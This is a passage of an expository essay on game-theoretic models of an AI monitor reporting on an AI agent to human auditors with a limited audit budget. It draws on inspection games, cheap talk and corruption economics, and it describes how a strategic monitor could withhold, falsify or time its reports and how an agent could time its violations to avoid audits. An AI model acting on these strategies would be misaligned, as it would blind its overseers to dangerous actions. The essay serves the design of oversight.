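# Strategic AI monitors and limited human auditing: inspection-game and signaling models

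## The agent, the monitor and the auditor

A developer who deploys an AI system that could do harm can set a second AI system to watch it and report dangerous actions to a human. The human then has much less to read but depends on the second system's reports for oversight. If training has left that system with aims of its own, it may report harmless actions as dangerous or fail to report dangerous ones, and the human has time to check only a few cases. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several models relevant to this problem. Most come from economics and arms control, and the watcher in them is usually a person, such as a police officer, a foreman or an employee who might report wrongdoing.

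### What each player sees and does

The agent is the AI system that does the work and may or may not misbehave. The monitor is the AI system that watches the agent and sends a report on each action. A report that the action is dangerous is called an accusation, and a report that it is not is called a clearance. The auditor is the human or team that receives these reports and decides which actions to audit. An audit is a check that takes resources and reveals whether an action was dangerous, perfectly in the simplest models and with some error in others. The audit budget is the largest number of audits the auditor can carry out in a period.

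Economists usually call the auditor the principal and often call the monitor a supervisor or an enforcer. Some AI papers call the monitor the auditor, which can be confusing.

The agent knows what it did. The monitor sees the action, or some imperfect evidence about it, if it looks. The auditor sees only reports, and learns the truth only about the actions he or she audits. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper on firms and public agencies, Tirole (1985) separates "primitive" information, which a party observes because of its position, from "communicative" information, which one party reports to another. The two differ only when a party can misreport, as the monitor can here.

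A typical order of moves is this:

1. The auditor may announce an audit rule, for instance to audit every accusation until the budget runs out.
2. The agent acts, safely or dangerously.
3. The monitor looks or does not look, and then sends an accusation or a clearance.
4. The auditor reads the reports and spends the audits.
5. The auditor intervenes against the agent, or lets it carry on.

Not every model includes all of these steps. An inspection game has no monitor, so it omits the third step. Models in which nobody would believe the auditor's announcement omit the first. Some models add a side contract, an arrangement of threats or rewards between the agent and the monitor that the auditor cannot see.

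### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. An agent might get 1 for a dangerous action that nobody audits, −5 for one that an audit exposes, and 0 for a safe one. For an AI system, the number need not represent anything like a felt desire. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" only to mean that a training signal makes a behaviour locally more probable. A monitor's aims can be understood in the same way.

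A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. For example, an auditor might check 50 randomly chosen actions each day, so the agent cannot know in advance which ones the auditor will check.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If audits use any resources, an auditor who checks everything and an agent that always behaves safely are not in equilibrium, because the auditor could save those resources by not checking. But if the auditor stopped checking, the agent could gain by misbehaving. Inspection games therefore typically have an equilibrium in which both players choose their actions at random.

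Commitment is the auditor's ability to announce an audit rule and have the other players believe it. A railway has commitment if it promises to check one train in twenty and keeps checking even in weeks when every passenger has a ticket. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in *Inspection Games*, a survey chapter in a game theory handbook.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The basic game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) is zero-sum, so if an undetected theft of nuclear material is worth 3 to the thief, the inspector loses 3. The zero-sum property is less useful once a monitor joins the game, because two of the three players can then gain together while the third loses.

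### A thousand actions and fifty audits

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are dangerous, and the auditor can check 50 a day. Without a monitor, an auditor who picks actions at random has a 5% chance of checking any given one. The auditor then finds an average of 0.5 dangerous actions a day, and finds none on about 60% of days.

An honest monitor that never errs sends 10 accusations, and the auditor confirms all of them with 40 audits left over. But even an honest monitor can exceed the audit budget if it makes mistakes. If it catches every dangerous action and also wrongly accuses 5% of the 990 harmless ones, the auditor receives about 60 accusations and can check only 50.

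### Four ways a monitor can fail

A monitor may not read the agent's actions at all. In the example, a monitor that clears every action unread is right 990 times out of 1,000, so the auditor can learn very little about its effort from a high rate of correct reports. Good behaviour by the agent can itself lead a monitor to stop reading, because it has less reason to read when reading takes effort and rarely turns up anything. Agarwal and colleagues build this effect into their model of two AI systems.

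The monitor can also find a dangerous action and choose not to report it. Suppose it reports nine of the ten dangerous actions and clears the tenth. Every accusation the auditor checks is correct, so the monitor's record looks flawless. The auditor has 41 audits left for 991 cleared actions, which gives about a 4% chance of finding the missing one. In Tirole's human version, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and understates their number to the firm in return for a favour from the worker. Tirole expects most such favours to be something other than money.

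A monitor can also make false accusations. If it flags 190 harmless actions as dangerous along with the 10 that are, and the auditor cannot tell them apart, 50 audits will find 2.5 dangerous actions on average. A monitor might do this to use up the audit budget. A monitor might also do it because it is malicious, meaning that it gains when the auditor acts against an innocent agent it has accused. This kind of monitor does its damage whenever the auditor intervenes without checking.

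The remaining failure is harder to recognise because the monitor's reports are accurate until the failure occurs. A monitor may send true accusations for a hundred days so that the auditor comes to trust its clearances, then on day 101 clear the one action that matters to it. Until then its record is identical to an honest monitor's, so the auditor cannot tell the two apart by studying past accusations. A single-day model cannot represent this failure, because trust earned today is useful only if there are later days.

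These failures are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can worsen another. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, study enforcers who take bribes to hide real offences and enforcers who frame innocent people, or threaten to. They find that rewarding enforcers for reporting offences makes bribes less attractive to them but framing more attractive.

Their model also shows how withheld and false accusations do a common harm, which is to weaken deterrence. Let *f* be the fine for an offence and *p* the probability that an enforcer detects an offender. With honest enforcers, a person offends only if the gain exceeds *pf*. Now suppose that the enforcer takes a bribe in place of a report. The two bargain, and the bribe comes to a share λ of the fine, so an offender expects to pay only *p*λ*f*. Suppose further that the enforcer can threaten innocent people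 with a false report, and that an innocent person runs this risk at a fraction θ of the rate at which offenders face detection. The innocent person pays the same sum to avoid the report, and so expects to lose θ*p*λ*f* without having done anything. What deters is the difference between the two expected losses:

ĝ = (1 − θ) *p*λ*f*

where ĝ is the gain above which people offend. In the paper's numerical example the fine is $10,000, the probability of detection 0.11, the enforcer's share 0.7 and the framing ratio 0.3. Honest enforcement deters everyone whose gain is below $1,100. Bribery alone would cut that to $770, and bribery with the threat of framing cuts it to $539. The false report never needs to reach anyone for this to happen; the threat is enough. For an AI agent the lesson would be that an unreliable monitor does more than miss things, since it also shrinks the difference that good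 behaviour makes to how the auditor treats the agent.

### Where the models come from

The oldest of these models grew out of nuclear arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. This fixed number is equivalent to an audit budget. Dresher also warned that a violator might make detection less likely by tampering with the population from which the inspector samples.

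Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, divide research on arms-control inspection into three phases. Until 1968 it dealt mostly with a test ban and gave little attention to measurement error. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led researchers to study the accounting of nuclear material and the statistics of uncertain evidence. From 1985 the field had to address far-reaching agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, as well as what observers saw as verification failures in Iraq and North Korea. Other researchers have applied inspection games to tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution. The standard inspection game has two players, the inspector and the party under inspection, with no intermediary between them.

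The economics of enforcement starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motivation. He then asked how much enforcement and punishment would minimise the total loss to society. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied the same reasoning to enforcers, who also have costs and benefits. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Becker and Stigler examined bribery and considered two remedies, paying enforcers rewards and requiring them to post bonds. Tirole's hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent is closely related to this work and has the same three-player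 structure as the AI problem.

Theories of whistleblowing add the possibility of retaliation. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel model an agent that can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. The principal wants to act on the monitor's messages, but the more its decision to intervene depends on them, the more the agent can infer about what the monitor sent.

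Nearly all of these monitors are people or organisations. Tirole's examples of three-tier structures range from manager, foreman and worker to restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter. The mathematics applies to any monitor with payoffs and a choice of reports, human or not. But the assumptions about those payoffs (a desire for money, a dislike of risk, a fear of retaliation) draw on what people are like.

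### What AI research has modelled so far

AI papers from 2025 and 2026 have begun to model parts of the problem. Researchers have also modeled AI control as a game. AI control is the study of how to limit harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. As of October 2026, a limited search had found no published model that combines a strategic AI monitor that freely chooses its accusations with a cap on human audits, but the search may well have missed one.

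The closest match is the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, in which one AI system solves problems and another decides whether to flag the answers. Both respond to rewards, so the monitor is also a player. But its checks have a cost, and the basic model has no human with a fixed number of audits.

Other papers model scarce auditing without the monitor. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose assigning limited reviewers using Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker responds to it. They deliberately place the strategic behaviour in people and institutions, not in the AI model. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), agents misreport their own type, and no third party reports on them. The paper has an explicit audit budget, but it limits the expected number of audits, whereas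 the example above limits the number on any given day. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) sets an auditor directly against an AI developer, and *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) likewise makes the regulated system the strategic player.

For now, conclusions about the whole arrangement have to come from models of its parts. This calls for some caution, because a result that holds for one part can fail when another is added. In Tirole's example, the production engineer on a fixed wage has no reason to lie about the faulty pieces, so the firm gets honest reports by paying only that wage. But if the engineer and the worker can exchange hidden favours, and the firm can observe nothing else about quality, the reports become worthless at any wage.

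## Auditing without a monitor: the inspection game

Without a monitor, the auditor must decide how often to inspect the agent. The best result the auditor can achieve this way is a useful baseline, because a monitor is worth having only if its reports improve on that result.

### Deriving the equilibrium

For each action, the agent chooses whether to behave safely or commit a violation. The auditor, who cannot see that choice, decides whether to audit. The agent gains *g* from a violation that isn't audited and loses *L* from one that is. An audit costs the auditor *c*, and catching a violation rather than missing it is worth *b* to the auditor. We assume for now that an audit always gives the right answer.

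| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −*L*, auditor *b* − *c* | agent *g*, auditor 0 |
| Agent behaves safely | agent 0, auditor −*c* | agent 0, auditor 0 |

If *b* < *c*, auditing is never worthwhile, so the auditor never audits and the agent always violates. If *b* > *c*, the auditor's best response to an agent that always violates is to audit everything, and the agent's best response to that is to behave safely. But if the agent behaves safely, the auditor has no reason to audit, and without audits the agent violates again. In each of the four cells, one player would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness.

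Suppose instead that the auditor audits with probability *p*. A violation then brings the agent, on average,

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* = *g* − *p*(*g* + *L*)

A safe action brings the agent 0, so it is indifferent between violating and acting safely when the audit rate is *p* = *g*/(*g* + *L*). At any lower rate the agent would always violate, so the auditor would want to audit everything. At any higher rate the agent would never violate, so the auditor would want to stop auditing. Only this rate can therefore be part of an equilibrium.

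The same reasoning gives the agent's violation rate. If the agent violates with probability *q*, the auditor gains *qb* − *c* on average from an audit, which is zero when *q* = *c*/*b*. With *g* = 1, *L* = 9, *c* = 1 and *b* = 20, the auditor audits 10% of all actions and the agent violates in 5% of all actions.

Oddly, each player's behaviour in this solution depends on the other player's payoffs. The audit rate depends only on the agent's *g* and *L*, and the violation rate depends only on the auditor's *c* and *b*.

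Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies a version of this game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The equilibrium chance of a check is the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 would mean checking one passenger in twenty. In equilibrium the fines also exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, even though the actual figures roughly fitted the formula for the checking rate. Avenhaus suggests this is because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before a check, and because passengers differ in how often, when and how long they travel. Recognising inspections would matter for AI systems too, because the derivation assumes that the agent cannot tell which of its actions the auditor will check.

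### The penalty paradox

If the agent's loss rises from 9 to 19, the equilibrium audit rate halves to 1/20, or 5%. The violation rate stays at 5% because it is *c*/*b*, which doesn't depend on the agent's loss.

Over 1,000 actions, the smaller penalty leads to an average of 100 audits and 50 violations, of which the auditor catches 5. The larger penalty leads to 50 audits and 50 violations, of which the auditor catches 2.5. If each audit costs the auditor 1 and each missed violation costs 20, the smaller penalty results in costs of 100 for audits and 900 for misses, and the larger penalty in costs of 50 and 950. The total is 1,000 under both penalties because the larger one saves 50 on audits but adds 50 in misses.

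Becker's analysis of crime gives the opposite answer, that a heavier penalty does deter, because it holds the probability of detection fixed. Here, the auditor responds too. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, credit this argument to the political scientist George Tsebelis. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, offers it as an explanation for the many field studies that failed to find less crime under heavier punishment.

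Changing the auditor's incentives can lower the violation rate. If audits become half as expensive, violations fall from 5% to 2.5% while the audit rate stays at 10%. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only what the other side does.

The paradox describes where behaviour eventually settles, which may take a while. On the day the penalty rises to 19, the auditor is still checking 10% of actions, so a violation now loses the agent 1 on average and the agent stops violating. The auditor has a reason to cut back only after audits have turned up nothing for some time. Someone who looked only at the first few weeks would therefore conclude that the heavier penalty deters violations.

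### Experiments with people

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction in a Leipzig laboratory with 196 people, who each made 30 decisions. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half of them could then steal from another participant, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to look and received 10 for finding a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. It went up halfway through the first experiment and down halfway through the second, to separate the effect of the fine from that of practice.

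With these payoffs, the equilibrium inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under the small fine and 5/25, or 20%, under the large one. The equilibrium theft rate is 50% under both.

Inspection fell under the large fine, but by less than the equilibrium predicts. Theft also fell, although the equilibrium predicts no change, and the fine affected theft more than inspection. Under the large fine, people inspected more than the equilibrium rate and stole less than 50% of the time. Under the small fine, they inspected less and stole more than the equilibrium predicts.

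These departures are consistent with each other. If inspectors look more often than 20% of the time, stealing loses money on average, so a thief who notices this is better off stopping. Each side seems to have responded sensibly to what the other was doing, without working out the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who made random errors, either in learning about others or in deciding, and concluded that real people make both kinds. On their account, punishment deters because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual assumption.

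However, the players had little chance to learn the overall rates, because they played only fifteen rounds at each fine, changed partners every round, and saw only the decisions of the partners they had just met. With several hundred rounds, they might have come closer to the equilibrium, and the paradox might have appeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a heavier penalty deters at first, but weaker evidence that it keeps deterring.

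### Announcing the audit rate

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor cannot commit to an audit rate in advance. If the auditor can, then with *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, announcing a rate of 10.1% gives every violation a negative expected payoff, so violations fall from 5% to zero. This takes almost the same amount of checking as in the equilibrium.

The value of commitment depends on how much harm violations do. Suppose each violation harms the auditor by 20 and catching it undoes that harm, so that *b* is still 20. Without commitment, the auditor loses an average of 1 per action: 0.1 on audits and 0.9 on missed violations. This is the same as it would lose by never auditing an agent that violates 5% of the time. With commitment, the auditor loses only what it spends on audits, about 0.1 per action, or a tenth as much.

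Von Stengel proves a general version, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s. Whenever the auditor prefers compliance to violation at the equilibrium audit rate, its best announcement is that same rate, and the agent complies. At exactly 10% the agent is indifferent, but we can assume it complies because the auditor could otherwise announce a slightly higher rate, which would make the agent strictly prefer compliance.

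Commitment also removes the penalty paradox. Raising *L* to 19 lets the auditor announce an audit rate just above 5% instead of 10%, which achieves full deterrence with about half as many audits.

The promise is hard to keep once the agent complies and every audit finds nothing. Von Stengel describes a commitment in which a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds others can verify, determines when to inspect, so the auditor does not make that choice each day. An organisation that reviews its audit spending each quarter and cuts whatever has found no problems has not committed in this sense.

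The auditor also needs reasonably accurate estimates of *g* and *L*. If the agent gains 2 from a violation instead of 1, the necessary rate is 2/11, or about 18%, and an announced rate of 10.1% does not deter it. Announcing a rate somewhat above the best estimate of the necessary rate is therefore safer, because the extra audits are a small burden compared with the harm from setting the rate too low.

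According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials have often complained that analysts assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that analysts cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by cheating. The same answer would apply to a developer who objects to models of a misbehaving agent, because the models need not assume that the agent will misbehave.

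### When the audit budget is too small

Announcing an audit rate deters violations only if the auditor has the capacity to audit at a high enough rate. In the example of 1,000 actions a day and 50 audits, the highest possible rate is 5%, but deterring the agent with *g* = 1 and *L* = 9 requires 10%. At 5%, each violation earns the agent 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average. If the agent treats every action separately, it violates in all of them, and the auditor catches 50 violations and misses 950.

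In this simple model, deterrence collapses suddenly as the audit budget shrinks. The auditor can deter every violation with 101 audits but none with 99. A real agent would probably gain more from some violations than from others, which would make the change less abrupt. With 50 audits and a loss of 9, the auditor deters only violations that would gain the agent less than about 0.47.

The auditor has two options that need no extra audits. One is to raise the penalty, which is much more useful here than in the uncapped game. At any loss above 19, the necessary rate drops below 5% and 50 audits are enough. At *L* = 24, 40 are enough. The other option is to spend all 50 audits on slightly fewer than 500 actions, those where a violation would be worst. This deters violations there but gives up on deterring them elsewhere. Avenhaus reports a related result from arms control, where the inspector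 should put more effort into the categories in which the violator gains most from cheating. Cheating is also concentrated in those categories.

An auditor with a fixed number of audits must also decide when to use them. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a set number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, the other side can count them as they happen, and a caught violation ends the game. If being stopped is the only penalty and every successful violation is worth the same, the best plan is simple random sampling, in which every possible set of 50 out of 1,000 actions is equally likely to be chosen.

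If the auditor can commit to this plan, the agent behaves safely while any audits remain and violates in every period after the last one. By his formula, the average number of these late violations is 950/51, or about 19, far fewer than 950. The agent waits because, besides incurring the penalty, being caught early would cause it to miss the unaudited periods at the end. Hiding the number of remaining audits would not reduce how many violations the agent can get away with, because it could violate from the first action until an audit caught it and still get away with about 19 on average.

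This depends on the auditor being able to shut the agent down permanently after one confirmed violation, and on the agent caring about later actions. If each action comes from a separate run of the system with no stake in the next, the single-action calculation applies again, and 50 audits deter nothing at *L* = 9.

Von Stengel also shows that, if the penalty is proportional to what the violation would have gained, the best probability of inspecting in each period depends on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many earlier violations went undetected. This is convenient for an auditor who learns the truth only about audited actions.

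### Audits that make mistakes

Real audits miss some violations. If an audit catches only 80% of the violations it examines, the agent's risk of being caught at any audit rate falls by a fifth, and the audit rate needed to deter it rises from 10% to 12.5%. Deterrence depends on the audit rate multiplied by the detection rate, so an auditor who examined every action would deter this agent even if the audits missed almost 90% of violations.

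An audit can also find a violation where none occurred. Suppose this happens in 5% of audits of safe actions and the agent then suffers the full loss of 9. Safe behaviour now carries an expected loss too, which weakens deterrence, so the necessary audit rate rises again, to about 13.2%. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same effect from framing, except that here the false finding is unintentional.

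An auditor who demands less evidence before calling something a violation usually misses fewer real violations but raises more false alarms. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which the data come from someone who may be trying to mislead the inspector. Avenhaus finds that when the inspector can commit to a standard of evidence, the best standard is the one that produces the fewest false alarms while still giving the inspected party no reason to cheat.

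Liu (2018), in *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond*, models a police officer who sees noisy evidence and decides whether to convict, without committing in advance to a standard of evidence. Both innocent and guilty people can put effort into looking innocent, but this is easier for the innocent. Liu shows that the officer always ends up using a cutoff and convicts whenever the evidence is more suspicious than that.

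In the equilibria Liu calls regular, where the guilty look suspicious and the innocent do not, an officer who comes to care more about convicting the guilty lowers that cutoff, as one would expect. In another class of equilibria, where the evidence is too thin to make either group look suspicious, the same change may make the officer more lenient. A lenient cutoff gives innocent people less reason to work at looking innocent, so the evidence separates the two groups less well, which in turn sustains the leniency.

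If this carries over to AI auditing, asking reviewers to be tougher may not produce more findings when the evidence is poor. But Liu's criminals always offend and choose only how hard to hide it, so the model cannot show how toughness affects the number of offences.

### Adding a tool that has no aims

Better information might help an auditor escape these limits. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) studies this possibility in financial auditing. A firm's manager may commit fraud, which is harder if the firm has strong internal controls. An AI tool examines the accounts and classifies the controls as strong or weak, sometimes wrongly. The human auditor reads the classification and decides how hard to look for fraud.

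With the tool, managers commit less fraud and auditors do less work. But a fraud that does occur is more likely, on average, to escape detection. The two changes cancel, so the overall probability of an undetected fraud is the same as without the tool. (The paper's abstract describes this as an unchanged chance of detecting actual fraud, but its second proposition has that chance falling.)

The cancelling comes from how the auditor decides when to stop. Suppose effort *a* leaves a fraud undetected with probability e^(−*a*), each unit of effort costs *k*, and an undetected fraud costs the auditor *D*. If *u* is the probability that there is a fraud and the auditor misses it, a little more effort reduces *u* at a rate equal to *u*, saving *Du* per unit of effort. The auditor works until this saving equals *k*, so the remaining risk is *u* = *k*/*D*, which does not depend on the tool. The auditor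 stops sooner after a reassuring classification and later after a worrying one, but at the same remaining risk.

Some numbers show the size of the effects. Let the manager gain 10 from undetected fraud and lose 10 if the auditor finds it, and let *D* = 10 and *k* = 0.5. Four firms in five have strong controls, which add 3.6 to the cost of fraud. The tool recognises every weak firm but only 40% of the strong ones. The paper's formulas then give these results:

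| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud | 10% | 8.5% |
| Average audit effort | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Share of frauds the auditor misses | 50% | 59% |
| Probability of an undetected fraud | 5% | 5% |

The exact equality depends on the assumed curve linking effort to detection, and a different curve would probably give a somewhat different total. More generally, an auditor who is free to choose how hard to work will use some of the benefit of a better tool to work less, which an auditor committed to a fixed amount of effort could not do.

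Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger also let the auditor adjust the tool to recognise weak controls better and strong ones worse, or the reverse. The setting that minimises fraud is not always the one that minimises the auditor's effort. In their numerical example, fraud is lowest when the tool never misses weak controls, and effort is lowest when it never misses strong ones, but fraud barely differs between the two settings (33.9% against 34.0%).

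The tool in this model makes errors but gains nothing from them, so the auditor can use its error rates alone to work out how far to trust a classification. This would not be possible if the tool chose its reports to serve its own aims.

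## What an accusation tells the auditor

Unlike the accounting tool, a monitor with its own aims can vary its errors from case to case. The information in an accusation therefore depends on the monitor's strategy, meaning which actions it would accuse in which circumstances.

### The same 49 accusations from two monitors

Suppose again that 10 of the day's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and that the auditor receives 49 accusations. An honest monitor with imperfect judgement flags 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so 49 audits find 9 dangerous actions. A hostile monitor, which gains when dangerous actions go undetected, flags 49 harmless ones, so the audits find none. The auditor can't tell the two lists apart before checking. Forty false alarms don't by themselves show hostility, since a monitor that pays a fine for every danger it misses may over-report without any hostile aim.

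The auditor could also ignore the reports and choose actions at random, or audit only actions that the monitor cleared. With 49 audits, the average number of dangerous actions found is:

| | Honest monitor | Hostile monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the accused actions | 9 | 0 |
| Audit at random | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Audit only cleared actions | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Random sampling with the full budget of 50 audits finds 0.5 dangerous actions on average, whatever the monitor does, because the auditor's choice doesn't depend on anything the monitor sends.

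If *h* is the probability that the monitor is honest, an auditor who follows its accusations finds 9*h* dangerous actions on average, which is more than random sampling finds whenever *h* exceeds about 5.4%. At *h* = 10%, the auditor expects to find 0.9 dangerous actions, but there is a 90% chance that the monitor is hostile and the audits find none. An auditor who cares mostly about the bad case might prefer random sampling, which finds about 0.5 on average whether or not the monitor is honest, or might split the budget between accusations and random picks.

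The hostile monitor keeps the auditor from finding any dangerous actions only because the auditor is mistaken about it. An auditor who knew that every accused action was harmless would choose from the 951 cleared actions and do slightly better than chance. If the auditor knows its strategy, the monitor therefore does best by making danger equally common among accused and cleared actions, so that its 49 accusations include 0.49 dangerous actions on average. The reports then don't help the auditor decide which actions to audit, and the auditor finds about 0.5 dangerous actions under any of the three rules.

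### When costless messages carry information

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and prove nothing by themselves. An accusation without evidence is cheap talk until someone checks it. It can still be informative if the sender wants the receiver to be well informed. A monitor that wants the auditor to catch dangerous actions has an incentive to accuse all of those actions and no others, so an auditor who knows this has good reason to audit the accused actions.

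The auditor has no reason to believe accusations from a monitor whose interests are opposed to the auditor's. If accusations made audits more likely, a monitor that wanted dangerous actions to escape would accuse harmless ones instead, and the auditor would stop responding. The result is a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. The same problem arises when the monitor wants the same response to every action, such as approval, because it would always send whichever message brought that response.

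Shared interests make informative reports possible but don't guarantee them, because babbling is also an equilibrium. If the auditor ignores all reports, a monitor gains nothing by choosing them carefully, and if the monitor doesn't choose them carefully, the auditor is right to ignore them.

In Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk (1982), the two sides' interests may overlap only in part. Suppose the monitor sees an action's severity, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The auditor wants to apply scrutiny equal to the severity, and the monitor wants 0.1 more than that. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual scrutiny and the scrutiny it wants. If the auditor took exact reports at face value, a monitor that saw a severity of 0.5 would report 0.6, so exact reports cannot be credible.

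A coarser report can be credible. Suppose the monitor reports "low" when the severity is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The auditor responds with the average severity of each group, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the monitor wants scrutiny of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to misreport. With any finer division, it would sometimes misreport. In general, if the monitor wants *b* more scrutiny than the auditor, the line between "low" and "high" is at 1/2 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 1/4, that line would be at or below zero, so only babbling is possible.

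This gives an auditor reason to be suspicious of precise severity scores from a monitor whose aims differ slightly from the auditor's own. A two-level report from the same monitor may be more believable than a score out of 100.

### Why a few audits make accusations credible

Now suppose the monitor gains 1 whenever the auditor stops an action, dangerous or not. Without audits, the monitor would accuse all 1,000 actions, and the auditor would ignore the accusations, knowing that only 1% were true.

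Suppose the auditor can audit some accusations before stopping anything. The auditor loses 1 for each audit and 20 for each harmless action it stops by mistake, and the monitor loses 9 when an audit exposes a false accusation. This is the inspection game with the same payoffs, except that the violations are now false accusations. In equilibrium, 5% of accusations are false and the auditor audits 10% of all accusations. The monitor accuses all 10 dangerous actions and, on average, about 0.5 harmless ones.

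About one audit a day is enough to make an otherwise worthless message true 95% of the time, even though the monitor gives no weight to the auditor's aims. As in that game, the auditor can eliminate the remaining false messages only if it commits to an audit rate in advance.

The penalty of 9 is very important. Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, studies a sender who wants a proposal approved, whether it is good or bad. A fact-checker commits in advance to how often it will check each claim, and a check sometimes fails to reach a verdict. An exposed lie leads only to rejection. Where the receiver would approve by default, a sender with a bad proposal copies the claims of senders with good ones, because copying may succeed and brings no extra penalty. Imperfect checks catch some of these false claims but do not make the sender more honest, and only checks that never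 fail can deter them.

Levkun also finds that it is best to check either every claim or none. When the fact-checker shares the receiver's aims and approval is the default, checking every claim is worthwhile if a check costs less than the probability that the proposal is bad, times the probability that the check works, times the loss from approving a bad proposal. If 1% of actions are dangerous, checks work 80% of the time and a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000, the auditor should check everything when an audit costs less than 8 and nothing when it costs more. An auditor with only 50 audits for 1,000 actions can't check everything, however little each audit costs, so the result is more useful for deciding whether a larger budget would be worthwhile than for deciding how to spend a small one.

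### Which lies survive

*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) helps model how a monitor lies when there are more than two levels of severity. In the paper's model, the sender always wants the highest possible response, and the receiver can give up some of its payoff to learn whether a claim is true. Here, the sender is the monitor, which always wants the harshest response to the agent.

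If all severities are equally likely, the best equilibrium for the auditor divides actions into three groups. The monitor reports the most severe actions precisely and truthfully. It lies about the least severe ones by giving them the same high scores, and the auditor audits some of these scores at random. The monitor sends a vague but true report for moderately severe actions, which the auditor never checks.

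When an action is in the middle group, the monitor doesn't exaggerate, because being caught would bring a milder response than a vague, true report would. If an audit shows that a high score is false, the auditor concludes that the action belongs to the least severe group, where the monitor does exaggerate, and responds mildly. Dziuda and Salas found a similar pattern in a model that Sadakane and Tam build on. In that model, lies are detected with a fixed probability that the receiver does not choose. Senders with low values imitate those with high values, and senders in between are honest.

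Audits deter false claims only if they show that a claim is false without showing what is true. Suppose a monitor reports a severity of 0.9 for an action whose severity is 0.4. If the auditor learns only that 0.9 was wrong, the response might be 0.1. If the audit reveals the true 0.4, the response is 0.4, the same as if the monitor had been honest, so the monitor loses nothing by exaggerating. Sadakane and Tam show that audits that reveal the truth eliminate deterrence and therefore all informative communication. At the same cost per audit, the receiver (here, the auditor) does better with audits that show only that a claim is false.

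Most audits of AI systems would probably be of the revealing kind, since an auditor who examines an action closely enough to reject a score of 0.9 will usually form a view of what the score should have been. The auditor would then need to discourage exaggeration in some other way, either by penalizing it directly or by trusting later reports less.

Sadakane and Tam also distinguish the information that each check produces from the honesty that the prospect of a check induces. In the auditor's best equilibrium, the cost of the audits exactly cancels the benefit of the information, so the whole gain comes from the added honesty. An audit programme that keeps exposing many false reports may therefore be working badly, because the monitor is lying more often than it would in the best equilibrium.

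If interests partly coincide, checking can achieve much more. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that even a small chance of detecting a lie can make full honesty an equilibrium. In the earlier severity example, where the monitor wants 0.1 more scrutiny than the auditor, a 5% chance of detection is enough. Suppose the auditor responds to a detected lie with no scrutiny if the reported severity was 0.5 or more, and with full scrutiny if it was less. If the monitor is honest, scrutiny is always 0.1 below what it wants, so its loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The most tempting lie gives it an average loss of about 0.012, because the scrutiny after a detected lie is so far from what it wants.

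The weak point is the auditor's response to a detected lie. A monitor caught lying after reporting 0.6 has most likely exaggerated only a little, so an auditor who responds with no scrutiny at all must hold a strange belief about what happened. The equilibrium permits this belief because detected lies never occur in it, so experience never contradicts the belief. Real auditors would probably respond less drastically, and full honesty would then require a higher chance of detection.

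### Better detection can lead to more lies

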